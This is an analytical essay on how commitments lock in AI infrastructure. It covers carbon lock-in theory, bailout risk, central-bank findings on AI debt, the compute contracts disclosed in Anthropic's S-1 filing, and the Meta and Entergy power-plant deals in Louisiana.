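A national energy system has too many parties for them all to meet, as three companies could. Unruh uses the term "carbon lock-in" for the joint growth of fossil-fuel technology and the institutions that govern it. This growth also binds the firms that build the equipment and the people who use it.

In his account of electricity, a government approves new power stations. As the system grows, power becomes cheaper and more reliable, so people use more of it and inventors find new uses for it. Regulators see the higher demand and approve more power stations. Roads grew in a similar cycle, in which drivers paid fuel taxes, governments spent them on roads, and the new roads encouraged more driving.

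Other parties also help hold existing commitments in place. Lenders prefer borrowers with collateral and a record of repayment, who tend to be established firms. Regulators avoid unfamiliar technology because a blackout could end their careers. The Portland Cement Association and the National Paving Brick Association were among the groups that lobbied for public roads in the early years of the American car. A firm with a better technology may not try to sell it if the firm doubts that the other parties will move too, which economists call excess inertia. The three-party example shows the same hesitation on a small scale.

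Much of this also applies to data centres. More computing power makes new AI products possible, those products create demand, and that demand helps justify the next data centre. Landowners, builders and equipment makers have an interest in the next project, as the cement makers did. Lenders may again favour companies that already own valuable assets.

The comparison with carbon lock-in is weaker when it comes to how long equipment lasts. Seto, Davis and colleagues, in *Carbon Lock-In*, attribute the strength of carbon lock-in partly to large capital costs and long infrastructure lifetimes. By a common rule of thumb, the building makes up only about a quarter of the cost of a new data centre, and the computers and other equipment inside make up the rest. Chips age much faster than power stations, so every few years the owner must decide again what to buy and from whom. The owner may choose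 the same supplier every time, but rivals get a chance at each purchase.

Distance also matters less for AI. People arranged their homes, shops and jobs around the car, whereas an office's AI service can often move to a data centre in another region without the staff noticing. Changing the software that connects staff to the service may be harder.

Unruh explains why a system lasts, which is a separate question from why any one company stays in charge of it. He notes that the US government sued General Motors under competition law while continuing to build roads. Likewise, a country that found it very hard to give up AI data centres could still break up or replace the company that owned most of them. However, widespread dependence on cars did not prevent a few companies from dominating the market. Unruh reports that the American car industry shrank from some 1,900 firms in its early days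 to three that held 90 per cent of the domestic market by 1955.

Carbon lock-in is not permanent in Unruh's account either. Gas lamps replaced whale oil, and electric lamps later replaced gas lamps. Trains took over from canals, and trucks later took over from trains. In a follow-up article, Unruh (2002) argued that escaping fossil fuels may require a push from outside the system. If that is also true of AI infrastructure, it matters a great deal whether voters and regulators stay outside the system or come to depend on it.

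### Who comes to want it to continue

Suppose a data centre pays $20 million a year in tax to a county with a budget of $100 million. If the council refuses the site at the outset, the county only goes without extra revenue. Five years later, the county has used the money to hire teachers and would have to dismiss them if it lost the data centre. The tax is the same, but teachers and parents would now campaign to keep the data centre.

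Jobs create a different kind of supporter. Technicians who run a data centre want it to stay open. Construction workers' jobs end when the building is finished, so they gain more from the next project and may press for expansion even if they have no interest in who operates the existing sites.

Pensions and savings spread the interest much further. *Progress and peril* (2026), the annual economic report of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, reports that US shares make up about 64 per cent of a leading global share index, and that households hold a larger part of their wealth in shares than they did a few decades ago. Millions of people who save through funds that follow such an index own part of the companies behind the AI boom, whether or not they know it. A rule that reduced AI companies' profits could then reduce the savings of the voters it was meant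 to protect.

Most savers will never lobby anyone, though. Unruh points out that fossil-fuel companies are few and can coordinate, while the people who would benefit from a safer climate are many and scattered. The owners of data centres and their large creditors have the same advantage over households and small customers.

A lender mainly wants its money back, which does not always require keeping the borrower in business. If another tenant would pay well for the building, the lender may be happy to seize it. If nobody else wants the building, the lender has a reason to extend the loan and support the borrower, and perhaps to ask the government for help.

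### From private debt to public guarantee

People call a company "too big to fail" when its collapse would hurt so many others that they expect the government to rescue it. That expectation alone can change what the company does. Suppose a lender sees a 5 per cent chance of losing its whole loan, so it needs about 5.3 per cent interest to break even. If the lender believes the government would repay it in half of those cases, it needs only 2.6 per cent. At the lower rate the company can afford to borrow more, and the added debt increases the damage its failure would do.

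Taxpayers may have to honour the guarantee even though no parliament has voted for it. This fits the fifth premise unusually well. The government can say in advance that it will refuse a rescue, but lenders may not believe it, because a rescue could look cheaper once a crisis begins.

Critics on both the right and the left expect this to happen with AI. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, a column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Horowitz (2026) argues that Washington is drifting back towards the bailout doctrine of 2008. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare to refuse bailouts.

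*The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) describes how a public backstop could take effect without any new decision. Private credit firms, which lend outside the banking system, own many AI-related assets, and many of their parent companies also own life insurers. If bad loans bankrupt an insurer, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders. This would protect savers, but the AI company that defaulted could still collapse.

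These writers oppose bailouts, so their warnings do not prove that lenders are counting on one. Loan prices are better evidence, and they give the idea little support. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) reports that private credit funds charged AI-related companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate and other companies 6.1. Lenders who felt sure of a rescue should have accepted a lower rate. By March, the price of insurance against default by the large cloud companies had risen, especially for those with weaker credit ratings. These prices might still reflect some hope of a rescue as well as a higher risk of failure, but they do not suggest that lenders regard the debt as safe.

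### What the central banks found in 2026

Large technology companies used to fund most of their investment from profits. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees documented a shift towards debt, including more than $200 billion in private credit loans to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing.

Much of the new borrowing does not appear as debt in the accounts of the company that benefits. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (BIS, 2026) calls this "shadow borrowing" and describes a typical arrangement. A separate company, in which a cloud company holds a minority share, borrows money and builds a data centre. The cloud company promises to rent the data centre for years, and the rent repays the lenders. The cloud company may also guarantee some of the debt. Insurers and private credit funds hold the loans, while banks provide further funding.

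The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimated in November that seven companies had about $3 trillion of AI commitments that they did not report as debt, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026). These leases, contracts and guarantees had grown faster than the companies' debt, which had passed $800 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a similar estimate from the Bank of England for the large cloud companies, of more than $4 trillion in debts and off-balance-sheet commitments combined.

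This is good evidence for the first premise, that commitments accumulate, but it does not mean that anyone is about to lose $4 trillion. Tenants get the use of a building for their rent, and a guarantor pays only if the borrower fails to repay. The parties may also be less tightly bound than the totals imply. The BIS annual report notes that many of the long leases contain exit clauses. A cloud company that used one could leave the lenders with an empty building, unless it had also guaranteed their loans.

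In January, Aldasoro and colleagues judged that these risks "appear moderate". Spending on data centres and chip factories was about 1 per cent of US output, similar to the shale-oil boom of the 2010s and half the size of the rise in technology investment during the dot-com boom. Even so, when earlier booms ended, growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average.

By November the boom had grown. The Federal Reserve found that borrowing for advanced computing had risen from under 6 per cent of bond issuance by financially strong non-financial companies in 2023 to about 31 per cent in 2026. It also thought investment might soon grow faster than in the telecoms boom of the 1990s, the Chinese business journalist 樊 (2026) reports in *美联储重磅报告*. It still considered US banks sound, although the largest had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers,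 private credit and utilities.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) likewise found the British financial system resilient so far. The Bank's main concern was that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made trouble in one place more likely to spread. It also warned that high public debt leaves governments less able to respond to a shock. Governments may therefore be unable to afford some of the rescues that people expect.

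The links that discourage a company from leaving by choice can also spread the damage when one is forced out. Penalties do not deter a developer that has gone bankrupt, and it may be unable to pay them. If it cannot pay, the cloud company and the utility in the three-party example would lose both their partner and their compensation. The BIS warns that if the large cloud companies cut their spending, many borrowers along the supply chain could struggle to pay their debts. It compares the present boom with those in canals, railways, electrification and the early internet, all of which ended with a fall in investment and a recession. Mutual commitments may therefore hold for years and then fail together. This makes them a poor basis for permanent lock-in, though regaining options this way could be very expensive.

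### When mutual commitments restrain power

Shared commitments can also make a failure easier to bear. Suppose a project could lose $90 million, enough to bankrupt any one of its three backers. If they share the loss equally, each loses $30 million and survives. Sharing works best when the backers earn their money in different ways. If all three depend on demand for AI, they will probably suffer other losses at the same time.

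Mutual dependence can restrain the stronger party as well. If ending a contract would cost a developer 40 and its cloud company only 2, the cloud company can press for large concessions. If it would cost each of them 20, either one would hurt itself as much as the other by leaving. Power therefore depends on how the exit costs compare. Two parties may both face very high exit costs without either being able to dictate terms to the other.

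A weak party can sometimes gain by binding itself to others like it. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, in *Coordination, commitment, and enforcement*, argue that this was the purpose of medieval merchant guilds. A ruler who robbed one foreign merchant lost little if that merchant stayed away, so no merchant could rely on the ruler's promise of protection. A guild could withdraw all its members' trade at once. Rulers had reason to welcome guilds because merchants who felt safe traded more, and trade did grow after guilds formed. Hospitals or small towns that bought AI services together could likewise threaten to withdraw all their business from a supplier.

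Guilds that survived after states could protect merchants often turned to enriching their members at others' expense. The developer, the cloud company and the utility could do something similar. Even if none of them could exploit the other two, together they could keep a new competitor off the site or pass their costs on to households that had signed none of the contracts.

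## How tightly are AI developers, cloud companies and chip makers bound to one another?

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must first disclose its finances. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did so in October and November 2026, in a registration statement called an S-1 and several amendments to it. Zinner (2026) writes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that before these filings, it was unclear whether the sums AI developers announced were minimum payments or only limits on what they could buy. The filings make this clear for Anthropic's largest contracts.

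### What Anthropic has promised

In its amendment of 10 November, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. That averages about $106 billion a year until the end of 2030 and $30 billion a year afterwards. Anthropic's existing contracts therefore constrain it much more through 2030 than afterwards, and its yearly obligations will fall unless it signs new ones.

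The clearest terms are between Anthropic and four of its suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum commitments to the three large cloud companies. Zinner describes the agreements with SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
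| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or block by block for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once a first fixed period ends in early 2027 |

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon include a true-up, a payment that makes up the difference if Anthropic spends less than it promised. If Anthropic bought only $100 billion of computing from Google by July 2033, it would owe another $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions, and get nothing in return. Anthropic cannot leave any of its three cloud contracts just because it needs less computing than it expected.

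Sean calculates that the three minimums average about $34 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so it would owe these three companies about half of its present revenue whether or not it used their machines.

### How much of the total is firm?

Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in AI commitments on 2 November. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of that came from agreements that a party could still end or that depended on conditions, such as a supplier raising money, securing a site or obtaining official approval. The other $682 billion is firmer, though it may still be possible to get out of.

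AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) gives a stricter count, based on a running list of such deals. It classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts, about half of the $900.9 billion, as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. The list covers only $671.5 billion of Anthropic's obligations, so the non-cancelable amount could be larger.

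Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements that have no fixed value yet, mostly for Google's TPU chips due for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It leaves this out of the total because the amount depends on how much capacity arrives, when, and at what price.

Announced targets are weaker still. In a funding announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic cited agreements with Amazon for "up to five gigawatts" of new capacity and with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for another five. These figures show the scale of the plans, but not what either party to an agreement would owe if the plan shrank.

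These distinctions explain much of why reports gave different totals for Anthropic's commitments. A confidential draft in September listed at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, according to a Reuters story carried by KSL, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*. The first public version, on 26 October, left the totals in its table of commitments blank, so journalists calculated their own. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added the estimate for future TPUs to $417 billion for other deals. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, included chip leases and reached as much as $750 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion.

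November's figure for Anthropic's obligations is almost three quarters higher than September's, partly because it covers more. The September figure covered only six partners, while the November total covers all of Anthropic's purchases and leases, including leases on sites that have not opened. Some of the growth was real. Google's minimum, for example, rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the October filing and the first November amendment.

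Even careful reports mixed minimums with maximums. Kahn wrote that Anthropic had pledged "at least" $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent company, SpaceX and Microsoft. That total adds the $269.4 billion in minimum commitments to the three cloud companies, listed in the October filing, to $120.5 billion for SpaceX. But the SpaceX figure is a maximum, and either side can cancel most of it by giving notice.

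### What would leaving cost?

Suppose a developer has promised to spend at least $110 billion, as Anthropic has with Amazon, and wants to leave after spending $30 billion. Under a true-up, it must pay the remaining $80 billion whether it leaves or stays, but it gets the computing only if it stays.

Now a rival offers the same computing for $50 billion. Without the minimum, the developer would save $30 billion by switching. But the minimum means it would have to pay both companies, for a total of $130 billion. Even if the rival charged nothing, switching would cost as much as staying. Rivals therefore can't win this part of the developer's business on price until the minimum runs out.

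If the developer no longer needs the computing at all, however, it owes $80 billion whether it stays or leaves, so the contract gives it no financial reason to keep its projects running. But because it must pay for the computing anyway, using it costs almost nothing extra. A training run worth only $300 million to the developer now looks worthwhile, even though it would have cost $1 billion at market prices. Minimum-spend contracts therefore encourage developers to use capacity they would not choose to buy today.

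The developer could also offer to buy its way out. Assume that the supplier must keep the capacity available unless the developer releases it, and could then rent it to other customers for $60 billion. The supplier would gain from any settlement above $20 billion. If the two agreed on $40 billion, the supplier would collect $100 billion in all instead of $80 billion, and the developer would save $40 billion.

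In a slump, however, other customers might pay only $10 billion for the capacity, so the supplier would demand at least $70 billion to let the developer leave. Leaving is therefore cheap when computing is scarce, but a developer is most likely to want to leave when there is too much of it.

The cost of leaving a minimum-spend contract also falls as the contract runs, which is the opposite of lock-in as path-dependence theorists describe it. Once the developer has spent $90 billion, it owes only $20 billion more. To become more tightly bound, the developer must keep signing new contracts at least as fast as it pays off the old ones. Anthropic has done so this year, but the smaller payments due after 2030 leave it a chance to choose differently.

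### Ninety days' notice

Anthropic's first agreement with SpaceX is large but can be ended early. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, gives the terms as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for more than 220,000 graphics processors, or about $45 billion over three years. Either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice, during which Anthropic would pay about $3.75 billion more.

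The companies have since signed larger agreements. Zinner reports that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026. Neither side can leave one agreement until January 2027 or another until March 2027. After those dates, either side can leave with 90 days' notice. At the full monthly rate, Anthropic would pay about $9.3 billion during the notice period, less than a tenth of the $120.5 billion limit.

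For a customer that values its freedom, these terms are much better than Amazon's. But they also let SpaceX leave. SpaceX's xAI division competes directly with Anthropic and could decide it needs the processors for its own models. Anthropic would then have three months to replace them in a market where large blocks of computing capacity can take years to build.

PitchBook nevertheless raised its score for Anthropic's "compute independence" from 5.0 to 8.0 after the first deal, partly because a contracted cost is easier to analyse than a fluctuating price. That seems generous, because a predictable bill helps investors forecast profits but does little for independence if a competitor can withdraw the service.

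Short contracts can also be expensive. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Rijo (2026) attributes the change to short-term computing in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic would have needed some of that computing under any contract, so the loss does not measure the price of flexibility. But it helps explain why a fast-growing developer might give up the right to leave in return for guaranteed capacity.

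### Customers who can walk away

Anthropic's customers are bound to it far less tightly than it is bound to its suppliers. Kahn reports that about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many can reduce their use or end their contracts with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which would cover less than two months of payments to suppliers at the average rate it will owe until 2030.

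That comparison makes Anthropic look weaker than it is, because most customers who can leave will probably stay for a while. Revenue grew by 47 per cent between the second quarter and the third. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it raised more by selling shares to the public. Even if revenue stopped growing now, Anthropic could pay its suppliers' bills for the next year.

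In the years after that, revenue of $68 billion a year would fall well short of the $106 billion a year that Anthropic owes on average until the end of 2030, even if it paid nobody else. The company wrote in the prospectus that it "must grow" its customer base and expand revenue rapidly to meet these commitments. A customer that leaves Anthropic may lose little, but if many leave at once, Anthropic could be unable to pay its suppliers.

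Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that a developer has to order computing years before it knows how much revenue that computing will bring. If it orders too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. According to EconoTimes, he said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the tenth percentile, which leaves about a one in ten chance of a worse outcome even if the estimate is right.

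Anthropic has responded by offering business customers lower prices if they sign non-cancelable, multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend. One commitment thus leads to others further down the chain, as the third premise of the argument requires. A hospital or bank that accepts the discount will find it harder to change AI supplier, partly because Anthropic finds it hard to change cloud supplier. Customers can still turn down the discount, though, and so far most of the revenue comes from those without such contracts.

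### Suppliers that invest, lend and guarantee

Google and Amazon each supply Anthropic with computing, own part of it and compete with it. They also sell Claude to their own cloud customers for a fee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. If Anthropic fell out with Amazon, it might lose sales as well as computing, and the true-up would not capture that part of the exit cost.

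Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in March. It also offered up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. According to Zinner, the additional money depends on Anthropic's revenue and on conditions in some of its agreements with other computing suppliers. Google can defer the part that depends on revenue, so that money could arrive late in a bad year, when Anthropic would need it most.

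Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and offered up to $15 billion more. Anthropic can draw the additional money in steps of $5 billion as it reaches milestones for computing capacity in its commercial agreements with Amazon. Expanding with Amazon therefore gives Anthropic access to more money, which it can spend on further expansion. This is the clearest self-reinforcing term in the filings, although the effect stops once Anthropic has drawn the $15 billion.

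Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When these fall due, Amazon may recover them by "set-off", which means deducting the debt from money it owes Anthropic. For example, if Amazon owed Anthropic $2 billion under certain commercial agreements, it could keep that money and reduce the loan to $4.2 billion, while other lenders would have to wait for Anthropic to pay them.

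The Bank of England described AI financing as circular. These arrangements are circular in the sense that a supplier invests in its customer, and the customer sends the money back as payment for computing. But Google's $10 billion and the further $20 billion equal only about a quarter of the minimum Anthropic owes Google. Amazon's investments, including money it has only offered, equal 30 per cent of the minimum Anthropic owes Amazon. Anthropic must get the rest from customers and other investors, so the suppliers' investments alone cannot sustain these contracts.

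Broadcom goes further by financing the rent on its own chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, from Anthropic in place of rent. Anthropic receives no cash. The notes normally carry interest of 9 per cent a year, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a breach period. Each quarter, Broadcom adds the interest to the debt. If Anthropic deferred $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

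Anthropic told investors that its loan from Broadcom creates potential conflicts of interest, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026). Broadcom benefits from high lease payments but needs Anthropic to be able to repay the loan. It may therefore be more patient with Anthropic than an ordinary lessor would be, but it also has a reason to discourage Anthropic from switching to other chips before the loan is repaid.

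In October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a $63 billion financing in which Broadcom acts as guarantor as well as supplying the equipment. A new company will borrow the money, buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment, and lease them to Anthropic. The three banks are arranging the first-lien loans, which are repaid first if the company defaults, and Blackstone, an investment firm, is providing the second-lien loans, which are repaid next. Broadcom has promised to support the value of the equipment up to the amount of the first-lien loans.

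The announcement gave no figure for the first-lien loans, so the numbers in this example are hypothetical. If Anthropic stopped paying with $40 billion outstanding, and the used chips would sell for only $15 billion, a guarantee of the full amount would require Broadcom to cover the remaining $25 billion. The banks would therefore rely on Broadcom as well as Anthropic, and a default would make Broadcom lose a customer and pay for its own old chips in the same year.

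A supplier with money in a struggling developer has a reason to keep supporting it, just as lenders have a reason to keep supporting a data centre that nobody else wants. But if the supplier lends more to protect its earlier loans, it may end up losing more.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has no public filing, so outsiders know much less about its contracts. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of them, slightly more than for Anthropic. About $300 billion is for Oracle, as part of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Another $250 billion is for Microsoft's Azure cloud service, under a promise OpenAI made when it restructured in October 2025. The list records contracts at face value and includes upper limits, so OpenAI may never have to spend some of this money.

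AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contract value. The contracts might be as strict as Anthropic's agreement with Amazon or as loose as Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, and their announced value would be the same either way. If the Oracle contract strictly required OpenAI to pay the full $300 billion, leaving at the start would cost that much. If OpenAI were spending $60 billion a year and could leave on 90 days' notice, leaving would cost about $15 billion. The cost of leaving could therefore differ twentyfold depending on undisclosed terms.

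Oracle has borrowed to build data centres for OpenAI and must repay its lenders whatever OpenAI does. OpenAI has already revised its spending targets. If it persuaded Oracle to accept a tenth less, Oracle would lose $30 billion over the contract and still owe its lenders the same amount. Unless enough other customers wanted the data centres, Oracle might have to accept, which is an example of the hold-up problem.

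Investors in Oracle have to judge how safe its very large contract with OpenAI is without knowing how easily OpenAI can end it. Microsoft has more protection because it earns large profits from other businesses and owns a stake in OpenAI. But if Microsoft presses OpenAI too hard for payment, it may reduce the value of that stake.

Anthropic's disclosures have gaps as well. Rijo notes that Anthropic redacted the prices of chips, the revenue targets for Google's funding and the capacity targets for Amazon's. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the November prospectus with the filings of Anthropic's suppliers, investors and hosts. It found eighteen relationships, but both sides had named only four of them. Akamai, a cloud company, reported a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic that the prospectus does not attribute to Akamai by name. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations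 of the same notes also differed by $15.7 billion. Outsiders can now estimate, but not calculate exactly, what it would cost Anthropic to leave its biggest suppliers.

### Who could hold whom to a contract?

Google, Amazon and Microsoft can demand payment under these minimums, and a court could order it, but no supplier can use the minimums to make Anthropic train a model or keep a service running. If Anthropic ran out of money, the three companies would have to claim alongside other creditors, except for whatever Amazon could recover by set-off.

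Suppliers such as Google and Amazon influence Anthropic through the terms on which they provide machines and money. Their shares do not let them direct the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, that carries no vote except where the law requires one. The founders together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board.

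Anthropic has limited means of making its suppliers deliver. It warned investors that the cloud companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that would help them compete. Microsoft has said that some of the processors it rents from others are arriving late. Anthropic may cancel blocks of computing that Microsoft has not delivered and avoid paying for them, but it would still lack the computing. To cancel with Google or Amazon, it would have to show a serious breach and give the supplier a chance to fix it.

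Amazon and Anthropic depend on each other, but not equally. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon makes up about 19 per cent of the $578 billion of future business that Amazon's cloud division reported in September, and about 12 per cent of Anthropic's own commitments. If the relationship ended, Amazon would lose a large customer and Anthropic a large supplier, but both would survive more easily than Oracle would without OpenAI. Anthropic is also harder to lock in than a developer with one supplier. It runs Claude on four kinds of chip and, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026), manages them as a single pool, so it can move work when one supplier is late or expensive.

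Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence further through its Anthropic Direct programme. Partners will find the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing from them. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. If the plan works, Amazon and Google will have less power over Anthropic, a competitor. But Anthropic will have taken on another long commitment, and the rent will be harder to reduce than a cloud bill with no minimum. A developer can therefore become less dependent on each supplier while its total commitments grow.

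Lenders may decide whether newer sites go ahead. Anthropic warned that some of its suppliers rely on outside finance to buy chips and build data centres. If lenders refuse or ask too much, a project may shrink, arrive late or never open. If nobody builds the data centre, neither the developer nor the supplier could hold the other to the original plan.

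## What do electricity deals for data centres commit the public to?

Households and shops that share an electricity supplier with a data centre may end up paying for the power station that supplies it. Unlike lenders, who can refuse to finance a data centre that looks too risky, these customers usually have no choice. How much they could owe depends on pricing rules that American states wrote long before data centres existed.

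### How a power station gets onto the bill

In much of the United States, a for-profit utility has a state-granted monopoly on delivering electricity. Its customers cannot switch, so a state commission regulates its prices. *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a Harvard Law School paper (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), explains that the utility files its accounts and proposes prices, and the commission decides how much the utility may collect in total and what share households, businesses and factories each pay.

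For a power station, the yearly sum is roughly:

running costs + depreciation + (rate of return × cost not yet recovered)

Depreciation repays the investment in instalments over the plant's expected life, and the return pays the investors. A utility earns a return on what it builds but only recovers what it spends on fuel and wages, so it has a reason to favour building.

Suppose a utility spends $3 billion on a plant and recovers the cost evenly over 30 years, at $100 million a year. A data centre signs a 15-year contract that covers the full $100 million each year, then leaves when the contract ends. The utility still has half its investment, $1.5 billion, to recover. This is a stranded cost, and unless somebody else wants the electricity, the commission must decide who pays it.

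If it chooses the other customers, they will owe $1.5 billion plus investors' return on the unpaid part, which at 7 per cent adds about $840 million over the remaining 15 years. A million customers would each pay an average of $156 a year for a plant they might not need. If the utility could earn $100 million a year after fuel costs by selling the electricity elsewhere, that would cover almost two thirds of the bill. If an old plant was about to close, the customers might benefit from the new one.

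The commission can also make shareholders pay. In 2019, South Carolina's commission barred a utility from charging customers for about $1.96 billion spent on an abandoned nuclear project, because the utility had deliberately withheld important information. But Martin and Peskoe write that regulators often let utilities raise prices when projects go over budget, so customers cannot count on such a ruling.

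### Meta and Entergy in Louisiana

Meta is building a data centre called Hyperion in rural Richland Parish, Louisiana. To supply it, the utility Entergy Louisiana asked the state's Public Service Commission to approve three gas plants with a combined capacity of 2,262 megawatts and an estimated cost of $3.2 billion. The data centre would draw twice as much power as New Orleans does on a hot summer day, according to The Lens, a local news site.

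The Louisiana Public Service Commission approved the plan by four votes to one on 20 August 2025. Its *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session* (2025) record that Entergy had reached a settlement with the commission's staff, the Sierra Club, Walmart and a renewable-energy association. Commissioner Foster Campbell, who proposed approval, called the project a chance to bring jobs to one of the state's poorest regions and said the settlement protected other customers. S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) reports that environmental, consumer and industrial groups objected.

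The commission sped up the case after Entergy argued that delay might send Meta to another state, according to a Citigroup report cited in Energy Connects' *Entergy to Build Three Gas Plants for Meta's Biggest Data Center*. This resembles the earlier race between two companies for one site, except that here states were competing for a company.

The most detailed public account of the contract comes from opponents of the project. Miller (2026), in *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC*, a filing for two non-profit groups, sets out these terms:

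- **Customer.** Laidley LLC, then a Meta subsidiary, signed the contract.
- **Length.** The contract runs for 15 years, with up to three extensions of five years each. The plants have an expected life of 30 years.
- **Payments.** Laidley owes a minimum monthly charge, which Entergy says will cover the yearly cost of the new equipment during the contract. It also owes a fee if it leaves early.
- **Guarantee.** Meta promised to cover some of Laidley's obligations, up to a limit.

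If Laidley takes all three extensions, its payments should last about as long as the plants. If it takes none, and Entergy recovers the estimated $3.2 billion evenly, $1.6 billion will still be unrecovered when the contract ends.

In October 2025, soon after the vote, Meta announced that a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl would own the data centre. Blue Owl took 80 per cent and Meta kept 20 per cent. The venture now owns Laidley. Meta rents the data centre on a series of four-year leases and could leave as early as 2033. If the plants had run for four years by then, almost $2.8 billion of their cost would still be unpaid.

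The opponents asked the commission to investigate, arguing that Meta could now leave after four years and that its guarantee might be worthless because it was no longer Laidley's parent company. They were right that the risk had changed, but Laidley still owes the minimum charges under the electricity contract for 15 years, even if Meta ends its lease. Whether the guarantee remains valid after Meta's sale of most of Laidley depends on its wording.

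Laidley could run out of money, since it is a company set up for one project and its new parent owns little besides the data centre. Entergy's other customers would then depend on a capped guarantee. Entergy told the commissioners that it had a legal opinion on whether the guarantee would hold, but according to the filing it never gave it to the other parties. Blue Owl and the bondholders seem to have bargained for more protection, since Meta must make up the difference if it leaves and the building sells for too little to repay them.

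Meta also kept the basis of its forecasts for jobs and power demand confidential. *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (McEwen, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a judge recommended making such information available through subpoenas, but the commissioners rejected the recommendation three to one. The same month, *Tracked changes* (Hawkins, 2026) revealed that an Entergy vice-president had twice written or suggested changes to commissioners' motions. Both facts make it harder for the public to find out whether the contract is bad for them, though neither proves that it is.

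### Seven more plants

In March 2026 Meta and Entergy agreed on seven more gas plants. Fortune (2026) puts the capacity of all ten plants at 7.5 gigawatts, which would increase the capacity of Louisiana's grid by more than 30 per cent. *Meta, Entergy in deal to triple power to Hyperion data center* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Entergy forecast $2.65 billion of benefits for its customers. In April the commission agreed, again by four votes to one, to fast-track the request (WBRZ, *PSC votes 4-1 to fast-track Entergy's proposal for billions in energy investments*, 2026).

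Hawkins (2026) found in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* that by November one of the first plants was over its original budget. If the three plants together cost 20 per cent more than planned, the extra cost would be $640 million. Even if Laidley paid its full share for 15 years, half of that would remain to be paid afterwards.

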